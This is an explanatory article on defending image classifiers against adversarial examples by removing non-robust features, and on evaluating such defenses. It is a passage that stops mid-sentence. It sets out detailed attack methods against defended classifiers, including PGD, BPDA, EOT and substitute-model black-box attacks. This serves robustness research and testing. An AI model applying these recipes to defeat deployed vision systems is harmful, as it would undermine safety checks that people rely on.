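# Removing or averaging out non-robust image features as a defense against adversarial examples

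## Non-robust features and the idea of removing them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a change too small for a person to notice could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The altered pictures also tended to fool networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different pictures.

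One explanation for adversarial examples is that some of the patterns classifiers learn to predict a picture's label are so faint that a tiny change to the picture reverses them. This has inspired a family of defenses that remove the faint patterns, either from the training pictures or from each picture before it is classified. If the explanation is right, removing them should make the classifier harder to fool.

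### The perturbation budget and the standard attack

"Slightly" needs a number. A digital image usually stores each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier should not respond to changes below the precision of its input, and they measured a perturbation $\delta$ by its largest single entry. That is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the limit on it is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

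$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each of the 3,072 colour values in an image may move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The other common choice is to limit the total change to the image, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. With the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, an attacker may change one colour value by half its range or thousands of values by very little. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, so results under the two budgets are not interchangeable.

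Both norms only roughly measure whether two images look the same to a person. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that its best model misclassified, and the people misclassified many of them too, so perfect accuracy at 8/255 is probably not a sensible target.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can matter for a linear classifier, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. On CIFAR-10, where $n$ is about three thousand, shifts of 8/255 move the total by roughly 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, whereas the attacker's shifts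 all move the total in the same direction.

In a neural network the gradient of the loss with respect to the image takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along its sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

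Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $L$ the training loss, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of perturbations within the budget and $\alpha$ the step size. Each round changes every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. A model with high clean accuracy can have almost no robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used standard training to produce a CIFAR-10 network with 94.1% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 0.7% under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

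Reports of robust accuracy should name the attack used, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. One of Mądry and colleagues' defended networks was 56.1% accurate against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Any such figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy that a better attack may lower, which is why most comparisons now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

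### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that maps an image to a real number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature could be how furry the object looks, or a weighted sum of pixels with no meaning to a person.

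A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on ordinary images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$, chosen separately for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,u(x,y)\,\right] \ge \gamma , \qquad\text{where}\quad u(x,y) = \inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta) .$$

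A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy problem in which a feature is both highly predictive and fragile. One input coordinate equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the $d$ other coordinates equals $\eta y$ plus random noise of variance one. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, any one of these noisy coordinates barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. After rescaling, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the first coordinate.

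Suppose an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that a linear feature's usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus $\epsilon$ times a ratio of two norms of its weights. The usefulness of the strong coordinate therefore drops from 0.90 to 0.84, while that of the average drops from 0.95 to $-0.95$. Under this attack, a classifier that uses only the average is wrong more than 99% of the time.

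Standard training has no reason to avoid such a feature. In the simplest version, a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y\cdot\left(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\right)\right].$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to one feature's weight is $-\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$, the negative of that feature's usefulness, and does not involve its robust usefulness. Training therefore raises the weight on any feature that correlates with the label, and in the toy problem the fragile average is the more useful feature.

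Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features like this by training a network on images that look mislabelled. They perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, for example, an image might show a dog but be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The network reached 63.3% when the target classes were random and 43.7% when a fixed rule turned each class into another. A network trained on the unaltered data reached 95.3%.

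The random-target figure overstates the case a little, because the perturbation can also carry faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to them. The fixed rule is a cleaner test because the robust features point to the wrong label and can only lower accuracy. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the random-target test to medical images. The existence of non-robust features, and the fact that networks learn them, seem to me as well supported as anything in this field. They also explain the puzzle of 2013, because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features in one network also flips them in another.

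The definition of a non-robust feature is less sound than the experiments. Goh pointed out that combining a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has non-robust features and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the natural data. This makes removing non-robust features difficult in practice, because there is no list of patterns to delete. Every defense of this kind needs a proxy for "robust", such as whatever an already robust network responds to or whatever survives compression.

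### Adversarial training, the method to beat

The established way to keep a classifier off non-robust features leaves the pictures alone and changes the loss. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta, x, y)\,\right], \qquad\text{where}\quad L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

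The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, in practice a few steps of PGD on each batch of training images. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The attack starts over each time the network is updated.

The toy problem shows how this discourages fragile features. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst perturbation for a linear classifier lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. A unit of weight on one of the faint coordinates therefore raises that score by $\eta = 0.03$ on average, but the attack lowers it by $0.06$, so a weight of zero is better. A unit of weight on the strong coordinate raises the score by 0.90 on average, and the attack lowers it by the same 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss gives clean accuracy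 above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while minimising the adversarial loss gives $p$, here 95%, for both.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports a similar result from a toy experiment, which trained a small model to represent a set of features, some of them designed to be non-robust. In settings where standard training kept every feature, adversarial training dropped only the non-robust ones.

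Adversarial training works on real images, but it takes more computation and lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps at 8/255, which takes about eight gradient computations per update instead of the one in standard training. In 2017, this gave 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, while standard training of the same architecture gave 95.2% clean accuracy. Results have improved steadily since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard for this setting, published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Those last two figures are the baseline for a defense that works by removing features.

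### Removing the features instead

Ilyas and colleagues also concluded from their framework that if a network learns whatever is useful, and only robust features are useful in its training data, then standard training should produce a robust network without generating adversarial examples during training. Tsipras and colleagues had already seen a small instance of this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier in the standard way, but only on the features that correlated fairly well with the label, and it was robust. As they added more weakly correlated features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

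Image features are not separate variables that can simply be deleted, so non-robust ones have to be removed indirectly. One way is to change the training data. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rewrite CIFAR-10 into a robustified dataset, in which, as far as possible, only the features that network used still predict the labels. Anyone can then train any architecture on this dataset with ordinary code and the usual amount of computation, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the robustness carried over to architectures other than the one used to make it. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one and also aims for robustness without explicit adversarial training by the person who uses it. Both methods require someone to run adversarial training beforehand to make the data,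 so they save computation only if people reuse the result.

The other approach leaves training alone and changes the input. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) filtered every image before classification by reducing the number of colour levels, applying JPEG compression, smoothing the image, or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Later variants average the prediction over many random versions of the image or rebuild the image with a generative model. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the main advantage is that such a filter works with any model and needs no retraining, although retraining on filtered images helps. An operator could therefore add one to a classifier that is already in service. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which redesigns JPEG, filters the input for the same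 reason, rather than hardening each model separately. Filtering adds computation to every prediction, and some filters require solving an optimisation problem for each image.

The two routes fail in different ways. Changing the training data leaves the fragile patterns in every test image, so the defense fails if the network still learns to use them. An input filter can protect a network that relies on these patterns, but only if it keeps them out. A filter $t$ followed by a feature $f$ is also a function of the image, $f(t(x))$, so the definition of robust usefulness applies to the combination, and the worst perturbation of the original image must be found *given the filter*. A filter that removes perturbations computed against the bare network may do nothing against perturbations computed to pass through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past the filters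 of Guo and colleagues with attacks that approximate the filter's gradient (BPDA) and average over its randomness (EOT).

Both routes are also limited because some adversarial examples may not involve non-robust features at all. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but hardly ever fool another, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the real classes. They seem to be accidents of a single set of weights. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this and replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause. How much this matters depends on the perturbation budget. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, such "adversarial bugs" made up as much as 64.3% of the successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at 1/255, but only about 0.2% at 8/255.

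## Testing whether a defense of this kind works

Failed attacks, however many, do not prove that a defense works, because a single successful attack would still refute it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that computing a network's true robust accuracy is NP-hard, even for a network with only one layer. Certification methods can prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure. In practice, researchers test a defense by attacking it in increasingly demanding ways and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

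When a defense is tested with several attacks, an image should count as correctly classified only if none of them fools the classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 100 clean images right, but one attack fools it on 30 of them and another fools it on 30 others. Its robust accuracy on those images is at most 40%, not 70%, because an attacker can try both.

### What the attacker knows

The tester first specifies the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, so that the test matches the claim. An attacker who doesn't know about an input filter computes perturbations against the network alone, so a defense that withstands this attacker may still fail against one who knows about the filter.

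A white-box attacker has the network's weights and the filter's code. If the defense is randomized, this attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not their values for a particular image. A black-box attacker can only send images to the system and read its output, which may be a probability for every class or just the most likely label. This attacker may also have some of the training images.

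Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that an image classifier can pass white-box tests and still fail against a less informed attacker. This differs from cryptography, where a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one. The standard white-box attacks, such as PGD, follow gradients. A defense can make its gradients useless without becoming robust, so an attack that ignores them may succeed where PGD failed. A fully informed attacker could use that attack too, so a white-box test that consists only of gradient attacks is incomplete.

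### PGD with enough steps

PGD comes first because it takes little compute and its settings are easy to check. At a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, it needs four steps just to reach the edge of the budget, and usually many more to find a good perturbation. The tester should add steps until accuracy stops falling. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) includes this check and shows accuracy leveling off smoothly as the steps increase. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defense.

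Levelling off shows that PGD has stopped making progress, but a worse perturbation may still exist. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The gap is often smaller. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a gap of about one point for forty steps of PGD with a loss based on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. Low accuracy under PGD is therefore enough to reject a claim of robustness, but high accuracy only justifies further testing.

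### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of the choices that a tester can get wrong. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same if all the network's class scores grow by a constant factor. Such a factor changes no prediction, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
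- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that turns the image into a particular wrong class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It lists a standard network's accuracy under this attack as 0.00% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

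AutoAttack is a minimum test because stronger attacks exist. The attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) succeeded on more images than AutoAttack against every robust model tested. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, so high accuracy under attack may mean a strong defense or a weak attack. They assembled their own sets of attacks and chose how many passes through the network each attack could use. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a set limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defenses, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

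Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, but AutoAttack has no special method for getting them through an input filter that destroys them.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer guide an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, a filter can cause it by rounding every colour value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient through the filter is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

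However, the filter has not made the network safe. The eight levels are about 36/255 apart, and a small change to a value near the midpoint between two levels can move it from one level to the other. If colour values are spread evenly, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move 44% of them to a different level. Each move changes the network's input by about 36/255, more than four times the attacker's limit.

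*Obfuscated Gradients* describes three causes of gradient masking in defenses. Rounding and other non-differentiable steps make gradients zero or wrong. Randomness makes the gradient from one draw unreliable for the next. Very long computations, such as an optimization loop that runs on every image, can make gradients vanish or explode. Of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, seven relied on one of these effects. Attacks designed to get around these effects reduced six of the seven to below 10% accuracy. The other two defenses both used adversarial training, and one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

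The same paper lists warning signs that a tester can check:

- One gradient step fools the model more often than many steps do, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- Random search within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy.
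- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Croce and colleagues followed up one such sign in a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. After AutoAttack's gradient attacks had finished, Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points, to a final 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%.

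The testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) automatically checks for these signs of masking before it runs its main attacks. One of its criteria is a gap of 0.15 between white-box and black-box results. Passing the check is weak evidence that a defense has no masking, because masking does not always produce these signs.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

An adaptive attack targets the filter $g$ and the network together. The network receives $g(x)$ instead of $x$. If $g$ is differentiable, ordinary PGD on the combination is often enough.

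If it is not, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Most filters return an image close to the one they received, $g(x) \approx x$, so the attacker can pretend, *only when computing the gradient*, that the filter does nothing. In the notation used earlier for PGD, the update becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z=g(x^t)}\right).$$

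In each step, the attack passes the current image through the real filter, computes the gradient of the loss at the filtered image $z$, and uses that gradient to update the unfiltered image. In the rounding example, this replaces the zero gradient with one that indicates which values to push across a rounding threshold.

If the filter changes the image too much for this shortcut, the attacker needs a smooth function $\hat g$ that imitates it. With $J_{\hat g}$ for the matrix of derivatives of $\hat g$, the gradient becomes

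$$J_{\hat g}(x^t)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z=g(x^t)} .$$

The attack must still use the real filter for the forward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that using the imitation for both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker against one defense and useless against another. Because every gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

Random filters call for expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker draws $K$ versions of the filter, $g_1,\dots,g_K$, at each step and averages their gradients:

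$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta, g_k(x^t), y)\right)\right).$$

The average gradient points towards a perturbation that works for most draws, which the attacker needs because the next draw is unknown. With too few draws, the average is too noisy to guide the attack well and the defense looks stronger than it is, so a tester should increase the number of draws $K$ until accuracy stops falling, as with the number of steps. This takes a lot of computation, since 100 steps with 30 draws each require 3,000 gradient computations per image. If a filter is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate each gradient in the average.

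For a filter $g$ that runs an optimisation loop, *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests searching only among images that $g$ leaves unchanged. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and then follows the gradient with respect to $z$ without having to differentiate through the loop. Defenses built on diffusion models need attacks designed for them.

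A successful adaptive attack shows that a defense fails under that threat model, but a failed attack is convincing only to the extent that the attackers tried hard, and they are often the people who built the defense. According to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that new adaptive attacks could break many recent defenses whose inventors had already tried to test them adaptively. Attacks by outsiders therefore deserve more weight.

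*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a standard checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, which calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack meets the last two requirements for ordinary networks, but someone still has to design the adaptive attack by hand.

### Attacks without gradients

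Attacks that use only the system's answers serve two purposes. They can expose masking, and they measure what a query-only attacker could achieve.

Some query-based attacks estimate the gradient by sending slightly different images and observing how the class probabilities change. Others need only the predicted label and use a binary search to find the boundary between two classes. Random defenses interfere with both kinds because the model's output may change even when the image doesn't. Mahmood and colleagues note that adding even a little random noise to each input may stop such attacks, so their failure against a random filter is weak evidence of robustness.

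The adaptive black-box attack avoids this by training a substitute for the defense. The attacker sends the available training images to the defended system and replaces their original labels with the ones it returns. The attacker then trains the substitute on the relabeled images, runs PGD or a similar attack on it, and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the defended system. If there are too few training images, the attacker can generate artificial ones and label them the same way.

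The substitute learns to imitate the filter and the network together, so it should rely on the features that get through the filter. A cruder version trains the substitute on the original labels and makes no queries, so the attack is the same whatever the defense is. Comparing the two attacks shows how much the attacker gains from querying the defended system.

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses against the adaptive attack, including feature distillation and a defense that applies a barrage of random transformations. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data. Seven of the nine defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. A defense that passes this test may still be weak, because perturbations made for the substitute do not always work on the real system.

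### Raising the budget

Every defense has to fail once the perturbation budget is large enough. With a budget of half the colour range, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so a classifier will give them all the same label and be right on only 10% of a balanced ten-class test. With a budget of the full range, the attacker can replace each image with a picture of something else, and accuracy should reach zero. If it does not, the attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

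Smaller perturbation budgets are informative too. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) used Auto-PGD to attack a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell steadily, from 81.10% at 1/255 to 49.12% at 8/255 and 11.97% at 16/255. The same architecture with standard training had 49.09% accuracy at 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and 0.07% at 3/255. A defense that reports 50% at 1/255 is therefore barely better than standard training, whereas 50% at 8/255 would be respectable.

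Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve instead of a single point. For each image $x$, they take the size $d(x)$ of the smallest successful perturbation that any of their attacks found. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of the $N$ test images for which this exceeds the budget:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\,d(x) > \epsilon\,\right].$$

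The curve, like a single accuracy figure, is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Curves for different defenses can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from the leaderboard's standard setting, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses changed rank by at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm. A ranking at 8/255 may therefore be a poor guide to which defense is better at 4/255.

### How many images the test used

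Strong attacks are slow, and testers often run them on a small sample. Suppose a defense classifies 60 of 100 attacked images correctly. With $\hat p = 0.6$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

which gives roughly 50% to 69%. A rival that scores 55 out of 100 on a different sample might well be the better defense. With 1,000 images the interval narrows to 57–63%, and with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 it is 59–61%.

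The number of images used in published tests varies widely. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) used 128 images for quick tests and 1,024 for detailed ones, which took several hours on a high-end processor. With 128 images, an accuracy near 60% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports ImageNet results on 5,000 images, which reduces the uncertainty to about 1.4 points.

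Two defenses are easier to compare when they are tested on the same images, because the images that both classify correctly or both get wrong cancel out when their accuracies are subtracted. A confidence interval for accuracy under attack accounts only for sampling error. If the attack was too weak, the whole interval is too high, and testing more images will not correct it.

### What the RobustBench leaderboard leaves out

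RobustBench compares models fairly only because it limits which ones can enter. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The classifier must in general have non-zero gradients. Without them, testers have to fall back on weaker attacks or design something like BPDA for each case.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image. Randomness adds noise to gradient estimates, and EOT does not always overcome it. It also blurs the meaning of robust accuracy, since an image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
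- It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

These conditions exclude most input filters. Reducing the number of colour levels breaks the gradient condition, and so does JPEG compression, because it involves rounding. Averaging over random versions of an image normally breaks the condition on randomness, and rebuilding each image by solving an optimisation problem breaks the last condition. Croce and colleagues say they will relax the conditions if someone finds a reliable standard test for such models. According to the website, adaptive tests are valuable but take too much time and are too specific to each defense to standardise.

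A filter's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it. Its inventors can run AutoAttack themselves, but their result is not comparable with those on the leaderboard until an adaptive attack has also failed against the filter. Training on a robustified dataset produces an ordinary network that meets all three conditions, so AutoAttack is a fair first test of it, although a training set can also produce a network with masked gradients.

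### The figures to beat

Bunzel reviewed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, when its records still dated from 2024. The table also includes one ImageNet result from outside the leaderboard's top entries.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training alone | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |
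| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training alone | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 78.86% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training on web-scale data | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The last row comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, who trained a very large network on a web collection of images before training it on ImageNet. They report a gain of 11.4 points over the previous record under AutoAttack. Their results table gives no budget for the 71.0%, but the gain is consistent with the earlier 59.56% at 4/255.

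MeanSparse is itself a way of removing non-robust features inside a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel of a layer, it computes the mean and standard deviation over the training set, and it replaces any value within a chosen fraction of a standard deviation of the mean with the mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. When the method was applied to a network with standard training, accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 was only 0.01%, so the records still depend on adversarial training.

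Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, because the gradient is zero wherever it replaces a value. They therefore ran further tests on a small network. A moderate setting of MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes MeanSparse would block. This attack lowered accuracy to 53.56%, from 53.89% under ordinary PGD, which is still above the 51.56% of the network without MeanSparse.

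These checks suggest that at least some of the gain is probably real. However, unlike BPDA, the adaptive attack does not restore the missing gradients, and the record result came from a different network, not the small one. The safer figure to use for comparison on CIFAR-10 is therefore 73.71%.

The best achievable score is below 100% because people misclassify some of the attacked images too, so the remaining gap is smaller than it looks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* estimates that people would get about 90% right. Its best model has a robust accuracy of 79.49% when the 727 images that the study judged to no longer show the labelled object clearly are excluded.

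## How much accuracy is lost when non-robust features go

A defense that removed every non-robust feature and damaged nothing else would still usually lower clean accuracy, because those features help predict the label. The loss depends on how well the remaining features predict the label.

### A worked example

The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues puts numbers on this. It has one strong coordinate, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a variance of 1. The average of the weak ones has the same mean but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so it falls on the correct side of zero with probability

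$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.03}{0.01}\right) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.87\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attacker who shifts every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label moves the mean to $-0.03$ times the label, and accuracy drops to $\Phi(-3) \approx 0.13\%$. A shift of 0.06 takes the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which doesn't change its sign.

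| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong coordinate | 95% | 95% |
| Everything, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Removing the weak coordinates lowers clean accuracy by about five points. A compromise that uses both kinds of coordinate doesn't help much, because when they disagree, the classifier can't distinguish an ordinary input from an attacked one. On ordinary inputs they disagree about 5% of the time, nearly always because the strong coordinate is wrong. After the attack they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong coordinate is right. Always following the weak coordinates instead of the strong one therefore raises clean accuracy by 5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 95 points.

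Tsipras and colleagues proved the general version. If the strong coordinate agrees with the label with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. More training data or a larger network would not raise these limits, because they hold even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data distribution.

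The bound assumes a budget of at least 0.06. If the attacker can shift each coordinate by only 0.01, the average of the weak coordinates is still right $\Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$ of the time, more often than the strong coordinate. Removing the weak coordinates would then lower both clean and robust accuracy, so a defense should remove only the features that the attacker can reverse.

### Removing weak pixels from MNIST

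In their MNIST experiment, Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. They treated each of the 784 pixels as a feature and measured the usefulness of pixel $i$ by its correlation with the label, $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ costs such a classifier $\epsilon$ per unit of absolute weight, so a pixel is worth using, roughly speaking, only if

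$$|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]| \ge \epsilon .$$

The perturbation budget was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain threshold, while standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with it.

Standard training on only the best-correlated pixels produced the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy described earlier. With only a few of the strongest pixels, the classifier was more robust than one produced by adversarial training. The size of this effect is less clear than its direction, because the paper's table gives the adversarially trained classifier 70.05% accuracy on clean test images and 74.65% under attack. This must be a misprint, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

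Some of the weak pixels were probably useless for classifying new images. In a finite training set, a pixel can correlate with the label by chance, just as 10,000 tosses of a fair coin often produce head and tail counts that differ by about 100. Standard training uses these chance correlations too, and dropping them doesn't reduce accuracy on new images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but lowers it when they are plentiful.

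### What non-robust features can do alone

For photographs, the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, described earlier, measured how well a network does when non-robust features are the only ones that help. For each training image $x$ and target class $t$, they searched within the perturbation budget for the image that a standard classifier $C$ assigns most strongly to $t$:

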